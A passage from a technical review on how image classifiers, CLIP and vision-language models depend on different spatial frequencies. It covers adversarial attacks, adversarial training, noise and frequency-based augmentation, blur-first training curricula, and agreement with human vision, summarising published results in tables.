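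Most waves are in those bands, which makes the 90% less striking. In the attacks, Nie and colleagues count frequencies from 0 to 30 as low. In an image 224 pixels wide, a common input size for CLIP, that range contains under 6% of the waves. If the same boundary applies to the gradients, a model equally sensitive to every wave would have about 94% of its gradient energy above it. CLIP, at 90%, would then be slightly more sensitive to a typical low-frequency wave than to a typical higher one.

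The number of waves in a frequency range also affects how large an attack must be. By the margin formula for linear classifiers, an l2 attack confined to the lowest-frequency 6% of waves would have to be about four times as large as one confined to the rest, even if every wave had the same weight. Nie and colleagues found a factor of eight with l-infinity limits, so the number of waves may explain much of the difference but probably not all of it. Either way, the middle and high frequencies as a whole are easier to attack because they contain more waves.

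Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, found no such preference in Qwen3-VL-2B, a vision-language model that answers written questions about images. They ran PGD with an l-infinity limit of 8/255 and confined it to low frequencies, confined it to high frequencies, or left it unrestricted. After each step they filtered the perturbation itself, so less of it should leak into other bands than in the l-infinity attacks of Maiya and colleagues. All three attacks succeeded more than 79% of the time on multiple-choice questions.

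Wani and colleagues conclude that the model depends on both low and high frequencies. But random noise confined to either band also changed about half of its answers, so much of the attack's 79% success rate may not depend on finding the model's weak points. The noise result is surprising because visible changes such as shifts, rotations and added text altered only 4% to 19% of the same model's answers in their other tests.

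These results for transformers, CLIP and vision-language models appear to conflict:

| Study | Networks | Test | Most effective frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caro and colleagues | ImageNet networks of several designs | Spectrum of PGD perturbations | Higher for convolutional networks than for transformers |
| *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* | Convolutional networks and transformers, images of 32 or 64 pixels | Low-pass filtering of finished attacks | Middle and high for convolutional networks, low and middle for transformers |
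| Nie and colleagues | CLIP, transformer versions | Gradients and band-confined attacks | Middle and high |
| Wani and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-2B | Attacks confined to two bands at 8/255 | Both bands |

Image size explains part of the conflict over transformers. The highest frequency in a 32-by-32-pixel image is about 23 cycles, so a CIFAR-10 image's entire spectrum falls within the range that Nie and colleagues call low. The CIFAR-10 results therefore don't cover the frequencies at which CLIP is most vulnerable. The finding of Caro and colleagues doesn't contradict the CLIP results either, because transformers can be vulnerable at lower frequencies than convolutional networks and still be most vulnerable well above 30 cycles.

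The difference between CLIP and Qwen3-VL-2B probably has more to do with attack strength. Nie and colleagues found the clearest contrast between bands at strengths below 4/255, while Wani and colleagues used a limit of 8/255. At that limit, both attacks succeed on most images, which hides any difference in how small a perturbation each band requires. Nie and colleagues also report that the image encoder of Qwen2.5-VL, an earlier model in the same family, follows the same pattern as CLIP. Measuring the smallest successful perturbation in each band for Qwen3-VL-2B would show whether it also follows this pattern.

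## What adversarial training does to frequency reliance

Adversarial training makes CIFAR-10 networks much less sensitive to high frequencies, and in some tests it makes them perform worse on the very lowest ones. Researchers often describe this as a shift of reliance from high to low frequencies, which fits CIFAR-10 fairly well. On ImageNet, ordinary networks already rely mostly on low frequencies, so they have less high-frequency reliance to shift.

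### Heat maps and corrupted images

The best-known evidence comes from Yin and colleagues, who drew Fourier heat maps of a CIFAR-10 network after standard training and after adversarial training, using the same waves of l2 norm 4 per channel for both. Adversarial training greatly reduced the error rate under high-frequency waves and slightly raised it under the lowest-frequency ones. Their ImageNet heat maps do not include an adversarially trained network.

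They also added random noise of norm 8 per channel, confined to one part of the spectrum. The adversarially trained network did far better against high-frequency noise. When the noise filled only the lowest 3 × 3 block of frequencies, the standard network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one. This low-frequency result is weaker than it looks, because the standard network already makes less than a third as many errors without noise (3.7% against 12.7%).

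Tests with ordinary image degradations give a fuller picture. CIFAR-10-C is a copy of the CIFAR-10 test set with 15 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths. Averaged over the strengths, the two networks scored as follows:

| Test images | Standard training | Adversarial training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 96.3% | 87.3% | −9.0 |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | −17.3 |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 87.1% | −7.9 |
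| Contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | −5.3 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 82.1% | +9.4 |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% | +15.0 |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | +23.4 |
| Average of all 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 81.0% | +3.7 |

Fog and reduced contrast mostly change an image's low frequencies, while noise and blur have a larger share of their effect at high frequencies, so the gains and losses match the heat maps. But much of the apparent damage from adversarial training arises because the adversarially trained network is nine points less accurate on unperturbed images. Relative to each network's own accuracy on those images, fog lowers the standard network's accuracy by 6 points and the adversarially trained network's by 15. The adversarially trained network loses fewer points than the standard one under each of the other 14 corruptions, including reduced contrast, where it loses 10 points and the standard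 network loses 14.

Fog is thus the only corruption in this set to which adversarial training made the network more vulnerable, beyond its general loss of accuracy. The results for contrast are mixed, because Yin and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.66% to 55.29% at the most severe contrast reduction.

*Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias* (2023) varied the share of high frequencies in added noise and found that adversarial training made networks much less vulnerable to high-frequency noise. Robustness to very low-frequency noise barely improved, but it did not clearly get worse.

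### The perturbations that fool a robust network

Yin and colleagues found that PGD perturbations against a standard network had roughly equal strength at all frequencies, while those against an adversarially trained network were strongest at low frequencies, with a spectrum like that of photographs. They suggest that this may be why the gradients of adversarially trained networks often look meaningful to people.

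An attack follows the gradient of the network it targets, so the perturbation's spectrum reflects what that network responds to. In support of this, *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that networks that relied more on low-frequency information also received perturbations more concentrated at low frequencies. This doesn't mean that a network has become more fragile at low frequencies. An attack concentrates its fixed perturbation budget where it does the most damage, and the network may have become more robust at every frequency but still be least robust at low ones.

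Swapping frequencies between adversarial and original images showed that middle and high frequencies cause most of an ordinary convolutional network's errors. When *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* applied the same test to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, low and middle frequencies caused most of the errors. The adversarial images made against this network still had more high-frequency content than the originals, but less than those made against the ordinary network.

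Adversarially trained networks still use frequencies above the very lowest. Wang and colleagues split CIFAR-10 images into low-frequency and high-frequency parts and tracked how well networks classified each part during training. Their adversarially trained network barely responded to frequencies above 12 cycles, but it did respond to the part above 4 cycles, which their ordinary network did not.

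### Smoother filters in the first layer

Wang and colleagues also looked for the change in the network's filters. A smooth filter, one whose neighbouring weights are similar, lets through little high-frequency content. This applies directly only to the first layer, because later layers don't receive the image itself. In pictures, the adversarially trained network's first-layer filters looked smoother than the ordinary network's. Smoothness is hard to judge in filters of only 3 × 3 pixels, but the difference was clearer in a network with 5 × 5 filters.

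They then smoothed the filters by hand, without any further training, to see whether this would make a network robust. To each weight they added its eight neighbours, multiplied by a constant ρ:

w(i, j) ← w(i, j) + ρ · Σ w(h, k), summed over the neighbours (h, k) of (i, j).

The table gives their results for ρ = 1, the strongest smoothing they tried. The PGD limits are in the l-infinity norm, and 0.03 is about 8/255.

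| Network | Unperturbed | PGD, 0.03 | PGD, 0.06 | PGD, 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.6% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Standard, smoothed | 63.1% | 8.6% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Adversarially trained | 70.7% | 40.3% | 13.8% | 3.8% |
| Adversarially trained, smoothed | 63.8% | 33.7% | 17.5% | 13.1% |

Smoothing lowered the standard network's ordinary accuracy by more than 22 points and raised its accuracy under the weakest attack to 8.6%. Wang and colleagues point out that the smoothed standard network is more accurate than the adversarially trained one at attack strength 0.09, but both scores are below the 10% expected from guessing. Smoothing the adversarially trained network improved its accuracy only against attacks stronger than those used in its training, and reduced its accuracy at 0.03.

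Smooth filters are therefore at most a small part of what makes a network robust. Even a very smooth 3 × 3 filter lets some high frequencies through, and later layers can amplify them. An attacker can also use low frequencies, which smoothing does not remove. Wang and colleagues conclude that robust networks tend to have smooth filters, but that networks with smooth filters are not always robust.

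### Low-frequency perturbations and high-frequency margins

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured margins in networks adversarially trained with l2 limits of 2 on MNIST, 1 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on ImageNet. The margins were much larger than after standard training, and on all three datasets they grew most at high frequencies. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network made no use of some high-frequency features that the standard network had used.

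They also recorded the perturbations that PGD produced while the CIFAR-10 network was training. Throughout, these had most of their energy at low frequencies and almost none at high ones. Training on low-frequency perturbations had apparently produced robustness to high-frequency ones. The ImageNet result is just as odd. The ordinary network's high-frequency margins were already much larger than the training perturbations, so those perturbations could hardly have reached a decision boundary in those directions.

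#### A dataset with two features

Their explanation is that a small shift of the training images in one direction can make a network drop a feature in another. To demonstrate this, they built a dataset of 10,000 points with 100 dimensions and two classes. Two of the dimensions carry the label:

- The first feature is +ε for one class and −ε for the other, so a single straight boundary separates the classes.
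- The second feature takes the values −60, −40, −20, 0, 20 and 40 for one class and −50, −30, −10, 10, 30 and 50 for the other. The classes alternate every 10 units, so separating them takes eleven boundaries.

The other 98 dimensions contain noise with a standard deviation of 1. A random rotation mixes all the dimensions, so the network cannot favour any of them from the start. Either feature is enough to classify every point correctly.

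When ε was below 0.2, the trained network barely used the first feature and relied on the alternating pattern. When ε was above 0.5, it used only the first feature, with one straight boundary. It classified all the test points correctly in both cases, and the results were the same across random seeds. Moving every point by about 0.3 along the first direction was enough to remove all the boundaries along the second, where neighbouring groups are 10 units apart.

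Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conjecture that training tends to put all the examples of a class into one connected region, with straight paths between them if possible. Once ε is large enough for training to find such a solution, the network abruptly switches to it. Adversarial training could work through the same sensitivity, by moving the images just enough to hide some features from the network.

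The experiment shows that a tiny change in the data can have a large effect in directions orthogonal to that change. It does not explain why adversarial training should remove high-frequency features in particular. The switch also works against robustness, because with ε at 1 the network relies on a feature that a shift of about 1 can reverse, while the alternating pattern would have allowed a margin of about 5.

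In a second experiment, which used real images, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues took a CIFAR-10 network with 90% accuracy, replaced 100 of its training images with versions perturbed by DeepFool, and continued training. The decision boundary moved much further away from those 100 images in the direction of the original perturbations. It moved far less around 1,000 unmodified images, and accuracy stayed at 90%. A few examples can therefore move the boundary, but mostly in the area around those examples.

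#### A simpler explanation

The perturbations may contain little high-frequency energy because the network has already learned not to use high frequencies. Changing a frequency that the network does not use would not help an attack. If the network began to rely on that frequency, the next attack would exploit it, and training would reduce the reliance again.

This is enough to produce the puzzle in a linear classifier. An l2 attack does more harm when the classifier's weight vector is longer, so adversarial training, like weight decay, shrinks the weights of faint waves the most. *The following figures are illustrative and use the strong and faint coefficients from the earlier toy calculation.* The strong one has μ = 10 and σ = 10, the faint one has μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.25, and the attack has an l2 limit of 1. The classifier now sees both coefficients. "Standard" means the weights with the highest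 accuracy on unperturbed inputs, and "adversarial" means those with the highest accuracy under attack.

| | Standard | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the faint coefficient, relative to the strong one | 80 | 0.58 |
| Accuracy, unperturbed | 98.7% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy under attack | 9.0% | 81.9% |
| Share of the perturbation's power on the faint coefficient | over 99.9% | 25% |
| Typical margin along the faint coefficient | 0.6 | 17.8 |
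| Typical margin along the strong coefficient | 50 | 10.3 |

Three quarters of the power in a perturbation against the adversarially trained classifier is in the strong coefficient, yet adversarial training increased the margin almost thirtyfold along the faint one. The margin along the strong coefficient shrank, which resembles the loss of robustness at the lowest frequencies in the heat map of Yin and colleagues. In real networks, however, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that adversarial training increased margins overall.

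The two explanations predict different results from training on low-frequency perturbations alone. If such perturbations are enough to make a network drop its high-frequency features, the network should still become robust. If the network drops those features because an attacker could exploit them, training against an attacker restricted to low frequencies should not make it robust.

Maiya and colleagues came close to testing this. They built each training perturbation from a low-frequency part with weight λ and a high-frequency part with weight 1 − λ, and trained ten networks per dataset with different values of λ. On CIFAR-10, robustness at first rose with λ and then fell steeply. The attacker therefore needs access to high-frequency perturbations during training, even if an unrestricted attack seldom uses them. This favours the simpler explanation, although the l-infinity limits on the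 perturbations caused leakage between frequency bands.

On Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, by contrast, more weight on low frequencies generally made the network more robust but less accurate on unperturbed images. ImageNet robustness fell only when λ reached 0.9. Maiya and colleagues attribute that drop to the loss of middle frequencies.

Neither explanation depends on high frequency as such. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also adversarially trained networks on images with reversed spectra, in which the strong coefficients are at high frequencies, and reported a similar effect on the margins. Adversarial training seems to favour strong coefficients whatever their frequency. But the network's design still matters. Reversing the spectrum leaves all l2 distances unchanged, yet it lowered accuracy under attack from 54.9% to 42.3% on CIFAR-10, though only from 76.0% to 74.7% on MNIST.

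### The objection from ImageNet

Maiya and colleagues object that the supposed shift toward low frequencies is a peculiarity of CIFAR-10. They applied three measures to networks before and after adversarial training, with l-infinity limits of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on the larger datasets:

| Measure | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient with respect to the perturbation during a PGD attack | Moves from high frequencies toward low ones | Already at low to middle frequencies, and becomes more concentrated there |
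| Accuracy under attacks confined to one frequency | High-frequency attacks work best before, low-frequency attacks after | Same overall trend before and after, with better accuracy across the spectrum |
| Change in the class score after deleting one frequency | Appears to move from high to low frequencies | Already largest at low frequencies, and changes at all frequencies |

Earlier researchers had applied the third measure only to CIFAR-10 and concluded that adversarial training shifts a network's reliance toward low frequencies. Maiya and colleagues argue that a network that already relies on low frequencies cannot shift toward them, and that adversarial training instead makes it more robust across the frequency spectrum.

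Adversarial training reverses the order of the frequencies only on CIFAR-10, but it also reduces reliance on high frequencies on ImageNet. The margins that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured there grew most at high frequencies, and the gradients in the table became more concentrated at low to middle frequencies. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) compared many ImageNet networks and found almost no high-frequency bias in the adversarially trained ones. Only networks without such a bias reached the highest adversarial robustness.

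These findings are compatible with those of Maiya and colleagues, because an ImageNet network can be most fragile at low frequencies both before and after adversarial training while its margins grow fastest at high frequencies. The loss of reliance on high frequencies, which appears on both kinds of dataset, is therefore the part of the shift claim that still holds. A matching increase in reliance on low frequencies is much less certain, because a network that stops using fine detail will have a larger *share* of its sensitivity at low frequencies even if its response to them stays the same or weakens.

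The claim that adversarial training makes networks more fragile at low frequencies has the narrowest support. It rests mainly on tests with fog and with large, visible waves added to CIFAR-10 images. For small adversarial perturbations, the larger margins suggest that robustness at low frequencies improves. Subramanian and colleagues also found wider noise channels in more robust networks, which is weak evidence against the idea that these networks simply rely more on low frequencies.

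### Recent robust networks and transformers

Most of these analyses used networks that are far less accurate than the best current ones. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) report a vision transformer that classifies 95.1% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images correctly, and 72.0% under AutoAttack with an l-infinity limit of 8/255. They trained it on 50 million synthetic images as well as the real ones. Its accuracy on unperturbed images is close to that of Yin and colleagues' standard network, so robustness does not require losing the nine points that their adversarially trained network lost. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, a transformer from the same study reached 76.9% on unperturbed images and 55.5% under attack.

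Huang and colleagues compared the spectra of PGD perturbations made to attack three kinds of classifier: a standard one, an adversarially trained one, and one built on a diffusion model, which learns to generate images by removing noise. For the third, they kept the diffusion model's internal representation fixed and trained only a linear layer on top.

On CIFAR-10, perturbations against the diffusion-based classifier had little high-frequency content, much like those against the adversarially trained network. Yet that classifier was only mildly robust. It withstood small perturbations better than the standard network but needed adversarial training to be competitive at larger ones. A low-frequency perturbation spectrum therefore does not guarantee robustness. Huang and colleagues scaled each spectrum to between 0 and 1, so their plots show how sensitivity is distributed across frequencies,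 not how large it is.

The ImageNet comparison used vision transformers for both the standard and the adversarially trained networks. Perturbations against the standard transformer relied less on high frequencies than those against the standard CIFAR-10 network, which agrees with the dataset differences that Maiya and colleagues found. But they had the strongest middle-frequency content of the perturbations against the three models, so in this comparison adversarial training reduced a transformer's reliance on middle frequencies. The diffusion-based classifier is harder to interpret here because its diffusion model works on a compressed version of the image, and the compression also affects the perturbation.

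Huang and colleagues also used diffusion models to improve adversarial training. Alongside the usual objective, they trained the classifier to match its representation of an attacked image to a diffusion model's representation of the original. With one million synthetic CIFAR-10 images, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 63.35% to 64.09%. The classifier's gradients shrank overall, with the largest reduction at low frequencies, where most of the remaining sensitivity was.

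When the researchers instead matched the classifier to a network trained to classify noisy images, its accuracy under attack fell to 62.62% and its sensitivity to middle and high frequencies rose. These differences are small and come from one network design, but they suggest that a robust network can become more robust by reducing its sensitivity to low frequencies, provided it does not start relying on finer detail again. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* likewise recommends that work on adversarially trained networks focus on low and middle frequencies.

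## What data augmentation does to frequency reliance

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of images, such as flipped, noisy or blurred ones. Unlike in adversarial training, the alterations are not chosen to fool the current network. Even so, adding random noise to the training images makes a network much less sensitive to high frequencies. The gains in robustness are mostly on noisy and blurred photographs and do not reliably carry over to adversarial attacks.

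### Gaussian noise drowns out faint waves

Yin and colleagues added Gaussian noise to every training image. At each training step they drew a new standard deviation, between 0 and 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and between 0 and 0.4 on ImageNet, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

This noise is equally strong at every frequency, whereas a photograph's waves get fainter as frequency rises. If pixel values again have a standard deviation of 0.2 and power falls as 1/f², the strongest CIFAR-10 noise is a fourteenth as strong as the photograph's one-cycle waves but slightly stronger than its 15-cycle waves. Under the same assumptions, the strongest ImageNet noise exceeds the photograph's waves above about 20 cycles, in images that can hold 112 cycles along each side. The noise makes fine detail unreliable evidence, so training reduces the network's dependence on it.

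For a linear classifier fitted by least squares, noise of variance s² adds exactly s² · ‖w‖² to the average loss, where w is the weight vector. Weight decay adds the same kind of penalty, so the weight decay formula applies with s² in place of λ. A wave with variance τ in the training images keeps a fraction τ / (τ + s²) of its weight. At the average ImageNet noise variance, a wave of one cycle keeps 99.9% of its weight, one of 50 cycles keeps 31%, and one of 100 cycles keeps 10%.

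The heat maps of Yin and colleagues are consistent with this. On both datasets, noise training greatly reduced errors under high-frequency waves and somewhat increased them under the lowest-frequency ones.

### Fog, noise and filters

Yin and colleagues tested the noise-trained network on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C and compared it with networks that applied a fixed filter, or "front end", to every image in training and testing. The low-pass front end kept the 15 × 15 lowest-frequency coefficients. The high-pass one removed only the waves that are constant across the image's width or height, about 6% of the total. The last column of the table is for AutoAugment, a set of image transformations that its designers tuned for accuracy on ordinary images.

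| Test images | Standard | Gaussian noise | Low-pass front end | High-pass front end | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 96.3% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 93.8% | 96.9% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 81.9% | 88.1% | 94.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 69.2% | 78.1% | 95.3% |
| Motion blur | 80.8% | 77.2% | 86.1% | 72.1% | 84.9% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 47.4% | 76.2% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 89.8% | 91.6% | 62.3% | 70.7% |
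| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 74.5% | 53.7% | 78.3% |
| Average of all 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 83.0% | 67.5% | 86.1% |

Noise training raised accuracy on shot noise by almost 25 points, but lowered it by 18 points on fog and 25 on reduced contrast. Accuracy on unperturbed images fell by less than three points, so a general decline explains little of the loss on fog and reduced contrast. Accuracy on low-contrast images also fell much further than after adversarial training, which left it at 77.0%. One plausible reason is that reducing contrast weakens every frequency component, and a network trained on noise has learned to rely less on weak components.

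To relate these changes to frequency, Yin and colleagues measured how much of each corruption lies in the high frequencies. For a corruption C and an image X, the share is

‖H(C(X) − X)‖² / ‖C(X) − X‖²,

where H is a high-pass filter that keeps waves with at least three cycles along both sides of the image. They averaged this over all images and severities, then plotted each network's change in accuracy, relative to the standard network, against it. For noise training, adversarial training and the low-pass front end, the fitted lines slope upward, with losses on low-frequency corruptions and gains on high-frequency ones. The high-pass front end lowered accuracy on every corruption, most of all on high-frequency ones.

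The trend has exceptions. Motion blur removes fine detail, so a network that ignored fine detail should handle it well. The network with the low-pass front end did, but the noise-trained network did worse than the standard one. The low-pass front end gained only 7 points on shot noise, so discounting high frequencies may explain only about a quarter of the gain from noise training there. White noise also disturbs low frequencies, and noise training exposes the network to those disturbances too.

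The ImageNet results are better evidence that fog is harmful because models rely on the lowest frequencies. The high-pass front end deleted less than 1% of the coefficients, again those for components that are constant along the image's width or height. This raised accuracy on fog from 57.2% to 64.6% and on reduced contrast from 44.5% to 49.1%, but lowered accuracy on unperturbed images by about one point.

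### Matching the spectrum is not enough

Frequency alone does not determine whether training on noise protects a network against a corruption. Yin and colleagues trained a network on low-frequency "fog noise", a random sum of waves in which each wave has the same typical strength as in the fog corruption. The network became more robust to single low-frequency waves, but its accuracy fell at every severity of fog, from 96.1% to 90.9% at the mildest and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the most severe.

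One explanation is that photographs concentrate most of their strength in low frequencies, so a network can learn to ignore high frequencies much more easily than low ones. The spectrum also doesn't show how the waves line up. For example, fog is a smooth haze that washes out the picture, while fog noise is a random pattern unrelated to it.

A later experiment supports the second point. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021) continued training an ImageNet network on images with altered contrast, which is also mainly a low-frequency change. Accuracy improved on fog, frost and brightness changes, and on some kinds of noise, which is a high-frequency corruption. It did not fall on unperturbed images. So a low-frequency augmentation can help against fog, provided it changes the image in a similar way.

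AutoAugment's effects are also hard to explain by frequency alone. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast operations, because those appear in the test, and it still improved accuracy on every corruption except pixelation. It did not produce the trade-off between low and high frequencies that noise training did. Some of the improvement may come from related operations that AutoAugment includes, such as automatic contrast adjustment and histogram equalization. Yin and colleagues attribute the improvement to the variety of the transformations, but they also point out that the AutoAugment network is less robust than the standard one at some frequencies.

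### Augmentations designed around frequency

Several groups have since tried to get the benefits of noise training without its losses.

Saikia and colleagues combined two networks by averaging their predictions. They trained one on noise and blur, and penalized differences between neighbouring values in its first layer's output, which smooths out fine oscillations. They trained the other on contrast changes. Both networks also used AugMix, which blends several randomly transformed copies of an image. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, they compared the pair with ordinary two-network ensembles:

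| Two-network ensemble | Error, unperturbed | Average error, corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Both with AugMix only | 10.9% | 39.1% |
| Both with AugMix, noise, blur and contrast | 11.0% | 29.0% |
| One with noise and blur, one with contrast | 11.4% | 28.4% |
| The same, with the smoothing penalty on the first | 11.7% | 25.9% |

The second row is the fair comparison because its networks were trained with the same augmentations. Assigning high and low frequencies to separate networks improved on it by only 0.6 points, and the smoothing penalty added another 2.5. On the full ImageNet, the complete method lowered the mean corruption error to 47.9, from 51.9 for the baseline ensemble, on a scale where AlexNet, an early network, scores 100. That baseline was trained without the extra noise, blur and contrast augmentations, so the four-point difference does not isolate the effect of specialization.

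Yucel, Cinbis and Duygulu (2023), in *HybridAugment++*, took the low frequencies of one training image and the high frequencies of another:

x = blur(x₁) + (x₂ − blur(x₂)).

The new image keeps the label of x₁, so its fine detail is no longer a reliable clue to the class. The swap is only partial, because with the usual blur, a pattern that alternates at every pixel in one direction keeps 57% of its amplitude from x₁. The mean corruption error on CIFAR-10, averaged over five network designs, still fell from 28.3 to 18.3. Accuracy on unperturbed images dropped by about a point.

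The full method reached 8.9 and recovered that point. It also exchanges wave amplitudes between images and applies ordinary transformations such as rotation and shearing, so the frequency swap alone does not explain the improvement beyond 18.3. On ImageNet, a stronger blur brought back the trade-off, with fewer errors on glass blur but more on fog, reduced contrast and unperturbed images.

Augmentation can also perturb images at randomly chosen frequencies instead of pushing a network away from high ones. Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio (2024), in *Fourier-basis functions to bridge augmentation gap*, added a wave of random frequency, direction and strength to each colour channel. An 18-layer network's accuracy on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C rose from 73.7% to 88.2%, and its accuracy on unperturbed images rose slightly. This result used separate normalization layers for the images with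 waves, which look very different from photographs. Without these layers, accuracy was 83.3% on corrupted images and about two points below the standard network's on unperturbed ones.

The waves covered the whole spectrum, so the method did not favor low frequencies by design. On ImageNet, the heat maps improved most at middle and high frequencies. The gain on CIFAR-10-C was much smaller when Vaish and colleagues added the waves to PRIME, an already strong set of varied transformations. Accuracy rose from 89.8% to 90.6%. On ImageNet, adding the waves to PRIME helped a 50-layer network more, raising its accuracy from 49.2% to 53.9%. Vaish and colleagues call their altered images "adversarial", but the waves are random and do not target the network. These results concern corruptions, so they are not evidence of robustness to attacks.

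Training networks directly to favor low-frequency features has achieved less. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) reports that training toward low-frequency activations raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by 0.3 points but lowered accuracy on unperturbed images by 0.6 points. *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) reports 93.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C using computer-generated images redrawn in different artistic styles, a method not designed around frequency. Variety in the training images seems to matter at least as much as control over their frequency content.

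### Starting with blurred images

Human infants see only coarse detail at first, which has led several groups to blur images early in training and sharpen them later. In *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, Raj and Gandhi (2025) trained CIFAR-10 networks for 200 epochs, with strong blur for the first 13 and weaker blur for the next 27. For the remaining 160 epochs, a fifth of the images were still blurred to preserve what the network had learned, and the rest were sharp.

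Showing blurred images first reduced the average error on corrupted images from 24.6% to 17.6% but raised the error on unperturbed images from 5.4% to 6.6%. Blurring a random fifth of the images throughout training gave errors of 18.0% on corrupted images and 6.2% on unperturbed ones, so nearly all the benefit came from including blurred images rather than from showing them first. The network that saw blurred images first did better on most corruptions, including noise and blur, but worse on brightness and contrast changes.

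*FastDINOv2* (2025) reports the opposite pattern for a network trained without labels, starting with low frequencies. That network handled fog, frost, brightness and contrast changes better than its baseline but was more sensitive to noise. The paper attributes this pattern to the high-frequency images that came later in training. Adding patches of Gaussian noise counteracted it. The order of training alone evidently does not determine which frequencies a network relies on. The results probably differ because Raj and Gandhi kept showing blurred images until the end.

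Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, modelled three aspects of development: sharpness, colour and contrast sensitivity, which is the ability to see faint patterns. For contrast sensitivity, they deleted every wave whose power fell below a threshold, and lowered the threshold as training went on. They then trained 50-layer networks with different combinations and measured their shape bias:

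| Developmental changes in training | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| None | 0.34 |
| Sharpness | 0.41 |
| Sharpness and colour | 0.44 |
| Contrast sensitivity | 0.73 |
| All three | 0.85 |

Contrast sensitivity also contributed most to robustness against corruptions and attacks. Blur removes fine detail whether it is strong or faint, while the contrast threshold removes faint waves at any frequency, so this result fits the earlier argument that faintness, more than frequency, makes a feature fragile. The evidence is indirect, since the experiment did not examine individual features, and each combination was trained only once.

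Lu and colleagues found that shape bias was lower when they shuffled the order of the developmental stages than when they kept the natural sequence. In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, Cai and Lin (2026) likewise found that adding infant-like stages before standard label-free training improved object recognition on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of image.

### Robustness to corruptions and to attacks

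An augmentation that helps with corruptions can leave a network more open to attack. Raj and Gandhi measured both for the same 18-layer design on CIFAR-10, using PGD with an l-infinity limit of 2/255, a quarter of the usual one:

| Training | Average error, corrupted | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24.6% | 54.3% |
| Blurred images first | 17.6% | 50.4% |
| Blurred internal activations first | 27.9% | 46.2% |
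| MixUp (blends of two images and their labels) | 19.0% | 68.0% |
| AutoAugment | 18.2% | 52.8% |
| Adversarial training, l2 | 16.3% | 21.0% |

MixUp reduced errors on corrupted images but made attacks more successful, and blurring the network's internal activations had the reverse effect. Starting with blurred images helped with both, but it protected against attacks far less than adversarial training did. Adding it to adversarial training gave no further protection.

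The attack results for HybridAugment++ also depend on adversarial training. Yucel and colleagues combined each version of their method with training on fast gradient sign perturbations and tested it with AutoAttack. The full method reached 46.0% accuracy, compared with 43.2% for adversarial training alone. The plain frequency swap between two images, which is the part of the method that most directly discourages reliance on high frequencies, reached 42.1%, so it did not improve robustness to attacks.

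The developmental training of Lu and colleagues had a larger effect, though it used no adversarial examples. It raised accuracy from 11% to 39% at the strongest PGD setting they tested. Adversarially trained networks also did well against gradient-based attacks but were weaker on random noise. Under severe impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels, the developmental network was about twice as accurate.

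### Agreement with human vision

A network can behave more like people without becoming more accurate. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the test images without changing the networks. They used a benchmark of distorted photographs that people had seen for 200 milliseconds each. Besides accuracy and shape bias, the benchmark measures *error consistency*, the extent to which two observers make mistakes on the same images. A value of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

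| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| CLIP | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| CLIP, blurred images | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

Imagen is an image generator that can also serve as a classifier, and earlier researchers had suggested that learning to generate images made it human-like. Wolff and colleagues point out that Imagen first shrinks each image to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. Shrinking images the same way for CLIP raised CLIP's error consistency to 0.35.

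The higher shape bias after blurring shows that CLIP could already recognize the shapes, but that texture had often outweighed them. The drop in accuracy to the human level probably explains little of the rise in error consistency. Observers with different accuracies cannot agree perfectly, but the overall accuracies of 0.78 and 0.72 would still allow a consistency of about 0.84.

Wolff and colleagues attribute the improvement to human contrast sensitivity. When an image appears only briefly, people see faint coarse patterns better than faint fine ones, much as if the image had passed through a low-pass filter. Using measured human sensitivity as the filter gave an error consistency of 0.365, almost the same as with the best blur. When they optimized a filter for error consistency, the result was also low-pass.

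This filter is hard to reconcile with the human channel that Subramanian and colleagues measured, which is centred at about 40 cycles per image. In an image 224 pixels wide, the best blur leaves only about 2% of a 40-cycle wave's amplitude. Different viewing conditions may explain some of the difference.

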